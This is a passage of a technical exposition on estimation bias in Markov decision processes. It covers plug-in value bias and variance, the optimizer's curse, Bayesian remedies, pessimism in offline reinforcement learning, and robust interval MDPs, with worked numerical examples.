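The bias comes from loops. In a process without loops, the agent visits each state at most once in a run, so the estimated probability of a path is a product of estimates from different states. If these estimates are independent and each is correct on average, their product is correct on average too. In a loop, the same estimate can appear more than once in the product, and the average of $\hat p^2$ is $p^2$ plus the variance of $\hat p$. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009) proves that the maximum likelihood value is unbiased in every process without loops and typically biased in processes with them.

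The bias also depends on how the engineers collect data. The bias in the earlier calculation arises when they fix the number of trials in a state in advance. If the agent instead runs until the process ends, the number of trials is random and the observed frequency of continuing is too low on average. In special cases, such as the process that pays 1 per step, this cancels the bias in the value. Suppose two complete runs last 5 and 15 steps. The process continued after 18 of the 20 steps, so the estimate of $p$ is 0.9 and the predicted value is 10, which is the average length of the two runs. An average run length is an unbiased estimate of the expected run length, so the prediction is unbiased even though the estimate of $p$ is not.

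### How large the bias and the spread are

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) derives formulas for the average error and the spread of a plug-in value. It assumes a finite MDP with discounted rewards and a fixed policy, which may randomise. Each state-action pair is tried a fixed, positive number of times, the outcomes follow a multinomial distribution, and the observed frequencies are used as the estimated probabilities. The paper also covers estimated rewards, but the main argument is simpler when the rewards for each state and action are known.

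Write $X$ for $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ and $\Delta$ for $\hat P-P$. The identity for $\hat V - V$ has $\hat V$ on its right-hand side, and substituting the identity into itself repeatedly gives

$$\hat V = V + \gamma X\Delta V + \gamma^2 X\Delta X\Delta V + \dots$$

Averaged over datasets, the term with one $\Delta$ vanishes, because the frequencies are unbiased. The term with two does not vanish, because it contains squares of errors. Mannor and colleagues stop there and approximate the bias by

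$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V \approx \gamma^2 XQV, \qquad Q=\mathbb{E}[\Delta X\Delta].$$

Errors in different states are independent, so only pairs of errors from the same state contribute to $Q$. Each pair is weighted by the expected visits to that state from its successors. Without loops, the process never returns to a state, so $Q$ is zero and the approximation agrees with Grünewälder and Obermayer's result.

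For the spread, the term with one $\Delta$ is enough. If the policy takes one fixed action in each state and $N_i$ is the number of trials of that action in state $i$, the formula for known rewards becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat V(s)] \approx \gamma^2\sum_i \frac{X_{si}^2}{N_i}\operatorname{Var}\left[V(s')\mid i\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $i$. A state contributes most when the policy visits it often, the engineers have tried it rarely, and its successors differ widely in value.

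The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of trials of the least-tried pair that the policy uses. With enough data, the standard deviation is therefore much larger than the bias. For the process that continues with probability 0.9, now with $\gamma=0.99$ and a true value of 9.17, the formulas give a bias of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 2.50 after 100 trials, and 0.007 and 0.25 after 10,000 trials.

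The approximation can fail badly when data are scarce. With 20 trials, it gives a bias of 3.4. Working through all 21 possible counts gives an average prediction of 21.1, so the true bias is 11.9. Most of this bias comes from the 12% of datasets in which the process never ends and the predicted value is 100. An earlier conference paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), shows that the series converges whenever the size of $\Delta$ stays below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.01 for $\gamma=0.99$.

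### The mail-order catalogue

Mannor and colleagues tested their formulas on data from a mail-order company that had to decide which customers should receive each catalogue. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. The state summarised how recently and how often a customer had bought and how much they had spent, with four levels for each, giving 64 states. They evaluated the company's historical mailing policy rather than one optimised on the estimates.

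Mannor and colleagues split the data into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, learned a model from each, and treated the model from the full data as the truth. With a discount factor of 0.98, the true value, averaged over states, was \$28.54. The 250 predictions averaged \$28.65, and the difference of 11 cents was not statistically significant. The predictions had a standard deviation of \$0.97, and 95% of them lay between \$26.59 and \$30.49. A company with only one subsample could easily have been wrong by a dollar per customer, although the average error in a feasible transition probability was only about 0.0006. Some of this spread comes from the rewards, which also had to be estimated.

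They repeated the test with larger subsamples of about 1.6 million observations and several discount factors. The table gives the standard deviation and the average size of the bias as percentages of the true value, followed by the ratio of the bias to the standard deviation.

| Discount factor | Standard deviation | Bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.57% | 0.12% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 3.37% | 0.14% | 0.04 |
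| 0.98 | 3.33% | 0.42% | 0.13 |
| 0.991 | 3.88% | 0.99% | 0.26 |
| 0.996 | 5.26% | 2.38% | 0.45 |

Mannor and colleagues conclude that the bias of a fixed policy's value is generally negligible compared with the variance, and in the 2004 paper they advise against correcting for it. The table supports this for most discount factors, but at 0.996 the bias is almost half the standard deviation. Even the smaller subsamples averaged about 10,000 observations per state, far more than an engineer would get from 20 trials of a robot.

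The formulas for the spread worked well on these data. With a discount factor of 0.98, the true value lay within two predicted standard deviations in 95.5% of the subsamples, close to the 95% expected from a normal distribution. At 0.996 the share fell to 92.2%. But in this 2007 test, Mannor and colleagues sampled single observations instead of whole customer histories, which ensured that the data satisfied the Markov assumption. In 2004 they had kept each customer's history together, and the formulas fit less well, which they attributed to customers not behaving like a true Markov process. The 2007 test is therefore stronger evidence for the mathematics than for forecasts of real profits.

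An online appendix by Mannor and colleagues gives the Bayesian version, which averages over possible true models. It adds a correction of the same form to the value predicted at the posterior mean to obtain the average true value. The version that averages over datasets instead adds the correction to the true value to obtain the average prediction, so removing the bias requires subtracting it. Confusing the two versions would give the correction the wrong sign and double the error.

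*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) uses the formulas to decide when a learning program has seen enough data. In an invented example about police patrols with 18 states, the estimated bias must be below 5% of the value and the estimated standard deviation below 2% in every state. When these conditions were met, the actual error was smaller than the estimated bias.

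The formulas for the bias and standard deviation need the true probabilities, but in practice users insert the estimated ones, so the formulas can miss estimation errors. Mannor and colleagues treat a transition that never occurred in the data as impossible and state that they do not account for the resulting bias. For the machine that ran 100 steps without a breakdown, the estimated breakdown probability is 0, so the formulas give a bias and standard deviation of 0, while the actual estimation error is 49.75. The Bayesian version avoids this if the prior gives every possible transition some weight. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of the breakdown probability is 1/102, and the predicted value falls from 100 to about 50.7.

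## Why choosing the best policy on the model inflates its predicted value

Engineers normally estimate a model from data, use it to compute a policy, and then use the same model to predict that policy's value. With many policies to choose from, some look better on the model than they really are, and a planner that searches for the highest predicted value is likely to pick one of these. This selection effect can occur even when every estimated probability is correct on average.

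### The argument step by step

Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy on the true MDP $M$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the plug-in policy, which is optimal on the learned model $\hat M$. Only $\hat\pi$ depends on the data.

In every dataset, the predicted value of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\hat\pi$ would not be optimal on the model. Now assume that the model does not undervalue $\pi^*$ on average over datasets. Finally, no policy performs better on the true MDP than $\pi^*$. Together these give

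$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}\big]\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}_{M}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\hat\pi}_{M}\big].$$

So the average predicted value is at least as high as the best value any policy could achieve, and the plug-in policy can't exceed that best value.

The first and last inequalities follow from the definition of "optimal". The middle one is an assumption about a policy that doesn't depend on the data. It holds with equality for a flat-prior MAP model if the MDP has no loops and the engineers fixed the number of trials of each action in advance. It can fail if the prior is too pessimistic about $\pi^*$, or if the MDP has loops, because nonlinearity can then make the prediction for a fixed policy too high or too low.

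Adding and subtracting the values of $\pi^*$ splits the estimation error into three parts:

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}-V^{\hat\pi}_{M}=\big(V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}-V^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}\big)+\big(V^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}-V^{\pi^*}_{M}\big)+\big(V^{\pi^*}_{M}-V^{\hat\pi}_{M}\big).$$

The first bracket is the plug-in policy's lead over $\pi^*$ on the model, and the last is its regret. Neither can be negative, so the average error is negative only if the model undervalues $\pi^*$ by more than their sum.

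When the objective is to minimise a cost, the inequalities reverse and the predicted cost is too low. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

### Ten equally good actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among ten actions, each with a true success probability of 0.5, and the engineers have tried each action 10 times. All ten actions are equally good, so any error must be in the prediction.

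With a flat prior, the MAP estimate is the observed frequency, which averages 0.5 for each action. The planner, however, reports only the highest of the ten. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one action has at most $k$ successes. The highest count is at most $k$ only if all ten counts are, which has probability $F(k)^{10}$, so the average highest count is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(1-F(k)^{10}\big)\approx 7.38.$$

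The average predicted value is therefore about 0.738, although the agent will succeed only half the time.

With $\alpha_i=10$, the MAP estimate is $(9+k)/28$, and the highest of the ten estimates is about 0.585 on average. The 18 imaginary trials shrink every deviation from 0.5 to 10/28 of its size, which reduces the selection effect from 0.238 to 0.085. This prior works well here because it pulls every estimate towards the true value.

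If every action's true success probability is 0.2, the same prior biases the estimates upward. The MAP estimate of an action chosen in advance averages 0.393, so the prior alone adds about 0.193. The best of the ten estimates averages about 0.466, so selection adds another 0.073. With a flat prior, the best estimate would average 0.406. The strong prior removes almost two thirds of the selection effect, but the prediction is still worse because the prior adds more bias than it removes.

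If the true probability is 0.8, the prior is pessimistic. The table gives the average best estimate in each case and splits the error of the $\alpha_i=10$ model into its two sources.

| True success rate | Best estimate, $\alpha_i=1$ | Best estimate, $\alpha_i=10$ | Error from the prior | Error from selection | Total error, $\alpha_i=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.406 | 0.466 | +0.193 | +0.073 | +0.266 |
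| 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.585 | 0 | +0.085 | +0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.967 | 0.667 | −0.193 | +0.060 | −0.133 |

In the last row, the model undervalues every action so much that even the highest estimate is too low, and the middle step of the argument fails. At a true success rate of about 0.62, this undervaluation and the inflation from selection cancel, so the average prediction happens to be correct. An accurate or conservative prediction therefore doesn't prove that selection had no effect.

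Suilen and colleagues used $\alpha_i=10$ for their MAP models, so an overoptimistic prediction in their tests could come from the prior, from choosing the best policy on the model, or from both.

### The shortcut with a flat prior

In version A of the shortcut example, the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.95 and the detour with probability 0.93. The engineers take the route with the higher estimate after 20 trials.

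| Traps in 20 trials | Probability | Route | Predicted value | Performance | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | shortcut | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.377 | shortcut | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0.264 | detour | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

The mean predicted value is 0.963 and the mean performance is 0.945. The best achievable value, 0.95, lies between them, as the argument requires.

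The estimate for the shortcut is unbiased, averaging 0.95 across all datasets because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But when the robot falls into two or more traps, the estimate is too low and the engineers choose the detour. The predictions for the chosen policy therefore include the shortcut's overestimates but not its underestimates.

In version B, the shortcut succeeds with probability only 0.85. The engineers still choose it in about 18% of datasets, where the prediction is too high by 0.11 on average. Across all datasets, the mean predicted value is 0.935 and the mean performance is 0.916, while the best achievable value is 0.93. Most of the gap between prediction and performance comes from choosing the wrong route, whereas in version A most of it comes from predictions above the best achievable value.

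### How later choices inflate earlier values

An MDP usually requires many choices in sequence. Value iteration gives each state the value of its best-looking action, and scores earlier actions using the average value of the states they may lead to. If selection inflates the values of the later states, that average is inflated too, and choosing the best-looking action one step earlier adds more inflation.

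*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes this for a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision-maker then picks one of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimated value in each situation is sensible, but averaging the estimated values of the chosen options overestimates the value of the whole tree. A 2007 paper by Rogard, Lu and Gelman, which the post discusses, explains why the calculation can't be simplified. Nested maximums reduce to a single maximum and nested averages to a single average, but a calculation that mixes the two has to be done level by level.

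Suppose an agent has to succeed at three stages in a row, and each stage offers ten actions like those above, with 10 trials per action. With a flat prior, the chosen policy's predicted chance of passing all three averages $0.738^3$, or about 0.40, while its true chance is $0.5^3=0.125$. The overestimate grows from a factor of about 1.5 at one stage to 3.2 over all three. Because there are no loops and the stages have separate data, the average prediction for any policy fixed in advance would be correct, so the whole excess comes from selection.

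Inflated values can also mislead the agent in states where it knows all the probabilities. Suppose it first chooses between two doors. Behind the left door are the ten actions with true success rate 0.5, and behind the right door is a single action that the engineers know succeeds with probability 0.65. The agent should go right. But in 85% of datasets, at least one action on the left has succeeded 7 or more times out of 10, and the plug-in policy goes left. The predicted value averages 0.75 and the performance averages 0.52. The agent knows where both doors lead, so its wrong choice of door is due entirely to errors in the estimated success rates of the actions behind the left one.

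### Why rarely tried actions win

An estimate based on few trials is more likely to be far too high or far too low. The planner ignores an action whose estimate is far too low, so that error doesn't affect the prediction, but it may choose an action whose estimate is far too high, which inflates the policy's predicted value.

Suppose an agent has one action that engineers know succeeds with probability 0.6, and ten others that each succeed with probability 0.5. If the engineers have tried each of the ten only 4 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeded 3 or 4 times. With a flat prior, the plug-in policy then chooses one of the ten over the better action. In almost half of all datasets, at least one of the ten succeeded every time, so the predicted value is 1. With 400 trials each, the chance that any of the ten has an estimate above 0.6 is well below one in a thousand.

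A stronger prior changes which rarely tried actions the policy favours. With $\alpha_i=10$, 4 successes in 4 trials give an estimate of only 13/22, or 0.59, so the agent correctly keeps the well-tested action. But an untried action gets an estimate of 0.5. If the well-tested alternatives succeed less often than that, the policy favours the untried action because of the prior rather than lucky data.

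### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its usual name. The paper is about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that a decision-maker who follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the contractor who bids lowest has probably underestimated the costs.

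Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their main examples and proves the result for unbiased estimates with the same chain of inequalities as above. In the simplest example, all options have equal true values and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It rises slowly to about two standard deviations with 30 options, according to a textbook passage in the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. In the ten-action example, the standard deviation of a frequency is 0.158, so the normal approximation gives an excess of 0.243, close to the exact 0.238.

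The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, but it shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than Smith and Winkler (2006) suggested. They simulated three options whose true values were $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in the simulation.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Disappointment, 2006 paper | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
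|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old figures. The corrected figures show that a decision-maker who picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time should still expect to be disappointed by about half a standard deviation.

Applying these results to an MDP by counting its policies greatly exaggerates the selection effect, because policies that share an action at some stage also share its estimation error. Many of the 1,000 deterministic policies in the three-stage example overlap in this way. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high with probability 0.75, so the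 value of the chosen option is overestimated on average. If the errors are always identical, choosing between the options changes nothing and the average error is zero. Positive correlation between the policies' errors therefore weakens the selection effect.

### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. The decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior distribution over the true values, then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the error model are correct, the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean on average.

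The proof is short. Let $D$ be the data and let $m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}_M\mid D]$ be the posterior mean of a policy's value. Once $D$ is given, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is no longer random, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(\hat\pi)-V^{\hat\pi}_M\,\big|\,D\big]=0.$$

This holds for every dataset, and therefore also on average over datasets. It holds no matter how the decision-maker chose the policy, as long as the choice used no information about $M$ beyond $D$.

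The reply is consistent with the curse, because the curse concerns an average over datasets and the reply concerns an average over possible true values. Smith and Winkler argue that decision-makers should average over the possible true values, because when they decide, they know the estimates but not the true values.

As an example of the remedy, suppose the true success rates of the ten actions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as a flat prior assumes. The engineers again try each action 10 times. The highest number of successes now averages 9.42. The posterior mean for an action with $k$ successes is $(k+1)/12$, so the predicted value of the chosen action averages 0.869. Its true success rate also averages 0.869, so the prediction is right on average.

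### Where the reply does not apply

The remedy applies to posterior means, but a MAP model contains posterior modes. In the example just given, the flat-prior MAP estimate for the winning action averages 0.942, about 0.07 too high, even though the prior is exactly right. Both estimates rise with the number of successes, so the planner chooses the same action with either one and only the predicted value differs.

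When actions have unequal numbers of trials, using posterior modes instead of means can also change which action is chosen. Suppose one action succeeded in 2 of 2 trials and another in 80 of 100. Under a flat prior, the modes are 1.00 and 0.80, so the plug-in policy takes the first action. The posterior means are 0.75 and 0.79, so a policy that used them would take the second.

The guarantee also depends on a correct prior. If all ten actions truly succeed half the time, the posterior mean of the winner under a flat prior averages 0.698, which is still 0.198 too high. Under the flat prior, a success rate of 0.9 is as plausible as 0.5, so lucky counts become good evidence of a better action. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, someone has to supply these distributions, and a commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* worries that the correction may hide old mistakes in the prior.

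Researchers who run many online experiments face the same problem. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when selection is involved. Their method estimates a prior from many experiments and adjusts how strongly that prior affects each experiment's estimate. In an expanded version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. An engineer who learns a single MDP may have no similar set of past cases from which to estimate a prior.

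The remedy requires the posterior mean of the policy's value, but in an MDP with loops this generally differs from the value computed with the posterior means of the probabilities. When every step has a negative reward, the computed value can be too high even with a correct prior. Someone who already has a policy can instead average its value over many MDPs drawn from the posterior, but finding the policy with the highest average is the kind of problem that Benyamine and colleagues describe as NP-hard.

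### Biases that fresh data do not remove

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that scoring a policy on a second model, learned from separate data, does not always give a fair score. It would if the estimates were unbiased and the inflation came only from choosing and scoring the policy with the same noisy data, as in the classic account of the curse. The paper's theoretical examples include models whose form is too simple and models that use regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a default value. Both can be accurate on the historical data and yet systematically wrong about the actions a new policy would take.

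A strong Dirichlet prior is a form of regularisation, so a MAP model can have the same problem. Suppose action $a$ succeeded in 400 of 1,000 trials, and action $b$, whose true success rate is 0.2, was tried only twice. With $\alpha_i=10$, the estimate for $a$ is 0.40, and the estimate for $b$ is at least 0.45 even if both trials failed, so the plug-in policy chooses $b$. If a second team runs two new, independent trials of $b$ with the same prior, its estimate will again be at least 0.45 and will appear to confirm the choice, because the prior biases both models in the same way.

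To measure how large such errors can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, closely following a published study but ensuring that no assignment rule could raise employment above that of random assignment. The standard model-based method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, while published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. This shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, but not that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the original researchers re-estimated the gains without a predictive model.

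Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two scored their policies with an estimated model. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse from regret and finds that the optimal correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce.

### Spurious correlation in offline reinforcement learning

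Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study the same effect from the side of performance. They consider an agent that acts for $H$ steps and has to learn from a fixed dataset. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the error in the estimated value of action $a$ at step $h$, taking the model's values for the next step as given. It is positive when the estimate is too low. Jin and colleagues prove that

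$$\text{regret}=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]+\text{optimisation error}.$$

Both expectations are over paths through the true MDP, the first under the learned policy and the second under the optimal one. The optimisation error is never positive if the learned policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state.

Jin and colleagues call the first term "spurious correlation". It sums the overestimates along the learned policy's path, so it equals the estimation error, the policy's predicted value minus its performance. The term would average zero if the errors averaged zero and the policy were independent of them. But both come from the same data, and choosing the policy favors actions with overestimated values. The second term, "intrinsic uncertainty", has no such dependence on the errors, because the optimal policy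 does not depend on the data.

A large spurious-correlation term does not always mean a large loss. Jin and colleagues illustrate this term with a set of actions that all have the same true value, where the highest estimate can be far too high if some actions have few trials. Because the actions are equally good, every policy is optimal and the regret is zero. In the ten-action example with true success rate 0.5, the spurious correlation averages 0.238, the intrinsic uncertainty 0 and the optimisation error −0.238. The loss appears when the actions differ in value, as with the two doors.

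To control the term, Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from each estimated value before the planner compares actions. The penalty is large for actions with few trials. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, the first term can't be positive, and the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The data then need to cover only the actions that the optimal policy takes. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, find that methods without such pessimism may need data that are informative about every policy, because overestimating a single policy's value can lead them to choose it.

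## Why a robust policy's predicted value is a lower bound

Robust planning, like the penalties of Jin and colleagues, guards against overestimated values. It uses a range for each transition probability and scores every policy by its worst result over those ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy's true value is at least its score. This holds for the highest-scoring policy too, so choosing it can't make the prediction overoptimistic.

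### Interval MDPs and the worst case

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower bound $\ell_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$. For a state $s$ and action $a$ with $m$ possible successors, the candidate distributions are

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\Big\{p \;:\; \ell_i\le p_i\le u_i \text{ for every } i,\ \sum_{i=1}^m p_i=1\Big\}.$$

Choosing one candidate distribution for every pair of state and action gives an ordinary MDP. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of all transition functions obtained in this way. The predicted value of a policy is its worst value over the set, and a robust policy maximises that worst value:

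$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{P},\qquad \hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{P}.$$

When the objective is a cost, the minimum and maximum change places, and the predicted cost is an upper bound.

The standard references for this max-min objective are Iyengar (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), although the idea is older. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) compare the objective to a game in which the planner picks the actions and an opponent then picks the most harmful probabilities.

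In the shortcut example, suppose the engineers know only that the trap probability lies between 0.02 and 0.10. In the worst case the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.90, so the robust policy takes the detour, which succeeds with probability 0.93. If the range were 0.02 to 0.06, the shortcut's worst-case success probability would be 0.94, and the robust policy would take the shortcut.

### Robust value iteration

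Robust value iteration works like ordinary value iteration, except that it uses the worst candidate distribution for each action:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

When the transition probabilities are bounded by intervals, the program can solve the inner minimum by sorting the successors by value. It first gives each successor its lower-bound probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the successors in order, lowest value first, giving each one as much as it can take up to its upper bound, until the total is one.

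Take an action with three successors of value 10, 5 and 0.

| Successor value | Interval | Point estimate | Lower bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. The successor with value 0 can take 0.3 before it reaches its upper bound. The other 0.2 goes to the successor with value 5, so the successor with value 10 stays at its lower bound. The worst-case average is $0.2\times10+0.4\times5+0.4\times0=4.0$, compared with 5.75 at the point estimate. No candidate distribution has a lower average, because any other one can be reached from this one by moving probability from worse successors to better ones.

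The values change in each round of value iteration, so the program has to sort the successors again. Assigning as much probability as allowed to the best successors first would give the best case, here 7.5. Suilen and colleagues use best-case planning to decide where the agent should explore, and worst-case planning to compute the policy they report.

### One bound for every policy

The central argument is short. Let $P$ be the true transition function. If $P$ belongs to $\mathcal P$, then for every policy $\pi$,

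$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}=\min_{P'\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{P'}\;\le\;V^{\pi}_{P},$$

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at one of its members.

A planner using a MAP model tends to select policies whose predicted value is higher than their true value. This cannot happen with an interval model that contains the true MDP, because no policy's predicted value is above its true value. The planner still selects policies with high predicted values, and these may be the ones whose predictions are least pessimistic.

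Any policy's worst value over the interval MDP is a lower bound on its performance, regardless of how the policy was found. This includes a plug-in policy computed on the MAP model. Its bound can't be higher than the robust policy's, because the robust policy has the highest worst value.

The exact formula for the estimation error of a fixed policy gives a second proof, which also shows how much the bound really requires. Let $\hat V$ list the policy's worst-case values and let $\hat P$ contain the worst candidate distribution for each state. As before,

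$$\hat V-V=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}(\hat P-P)\,\hat V.$$

Each entry of $(\hat P-P)\hat V$ is the worst-case average value of the next state minus the true average of the same values. If the true distribution is one of the candidates, this difference can't be positive. The factor in front counts discounted visits, which are never negative, so the estimation error is zero or negative in every state.

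The proof needs only that, in the states the policy visits, the average of the policy's worst-case values under the worst-case probabilities is no higher than their average under the true probabilities. Petrik and Russell prove a lemma to this effect. The bound can therefore hold even when some true probabilities lie outside their intervals. For example, if the true trap probability is below its interval, the shortcut is safer than predicted.

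### What the confidence level covers

Nobody can check directly whether the true MDP is in the set. Statistical methods instead produce sets that contain it with probability at least $1-\delta$, where engineers choose the error rate $\delta$. The argument above then gives

$$\Pr\big[V^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}\le V^{\pi}_{P}\ \text{for every policy } \pi\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The probability is that the bound holds for every policy at once. With $\delta=0.05$, at least 95% of datasets give a set for which all the predictions are lower bounds. A separate 95% bound for each policy would be weaker, because the bounds could fail for different policies in different datasets, and the planner might choose a policy whose bound has failed.

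This probability is over datasets, with the true MDP fixed. Petrik and Russell also prove a Bayesian version, where the data are fixed and the probability is over possible true MDPs. They take the posterior mean for each state-action pair and surround it with the smallest region of a given shape that contains the required share of the posterior. This construction can start from the same Dirichlet posterior as a MAP model, but it uses the posterior's spread as well as its centre.

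Petrik and Russell argue that, in the Bayesian setting, a region that protects every policy is stronger than necessary. Once the data are given, the robust policy and its worst-case values are no longer random, so it is enough to protect that one set of values. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse relies on the same reasoning and also needs a correct prior. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a small set of candidate value functions and builds regions that are safe for those. It then solves the robust MDP, and if the regions are not safe for the resulting values, it adds those values to the candidates and repeats. RSVF may never stop on its own, but it can then use the larger regions that protect every policy. In a one-step test that allowed violations in 5% of cases, the larger regions produced no violations and RSVF produced about 5%.

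If the true MDP is outside the set, the predicted value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Suppose the interval for the trap probability is [0.01, 0.06] but the true probability is 0.15. The robust policy takes the shortcut with a predicted success rate of 94% but succeeds only 85% of the time. The selection effect can also return, because when several intervals miss the true probabilities, the planner tends to choose actions whose intervals are too favourable.

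The error rate $\delta$ covers only bad luck in the sample, not a trap that the engineers left out of the model, a floor that becomes slippery after they collected the data, or states that omit something relevant. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that when there is no time limit, engineers must know which transitions are possible, or at least a positive lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Otherwise, no finite number of trials can exclude an unseen transition of very small probability, and such a transition can determine whether the agent eventually reaches its goal.

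### From counts to intervals

Suppose an action led to a given successor state $k$ times in $N$ trials. Each of the usual methods turns these counts into an interval that should miss the true probability with probability at most $\gamma_P$.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one. The interval extends on either side of the observed frequency $k/N$ by

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma_P)}{2N}}.$$

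The interval's width depends only on the number of trials, so a rare outcome gets as wide an interval as one that occurs half the time. The rare outcome's interval is wider than it needs to be, because its observed frequency varies much less.

The Wilson interval takes this into account. It contains every probability $p$ for which the observed frequency is within $z$ standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated for that $p$. Here $z$ is the $1-\gamma_P/2$ quantile of the normal distribution. A continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers, changes the condition to

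$$\left|\frac kN-p\right|-\frac1{2N}\;\le\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution rather than the normal approximation. It excludes a probability $p$ if, under $p$, the probability of a count of at least $k$ or the probability of a count of at most $k$ is below $\gamma_P/2$.

An MDP needs many intervals, and if even one misses the true transition probability, the true MDP lies outside the set. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual error rates, whether or not the misses are independent. To keep the overall error rate at or below $\gamma$ with $n_u$ unknown transitions, engineers set each interval's error rate to $\gamma_P=\gamma/n_u$.

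We can see the effect of this step with the ten equally good actions, each of which succeeds half the time and has 10 trials. If every action gets its own 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower bound exceeds 0.5 after 9 or 10 successes. This happens to a given action in about 1% of datasets, but to at least one of the ten in about 10%, and the planner then selects such an action. The prediction is therefore too high in about 10% of datasets, twice the 5% the engineers intended. If they divide the error rate by 20, because there are ten success and ten failure probabilities, the lower bound exceeds 0.5 only after 10 successes in 10 trials, which happens to at least one of the ten actions in about 1% of datasets.

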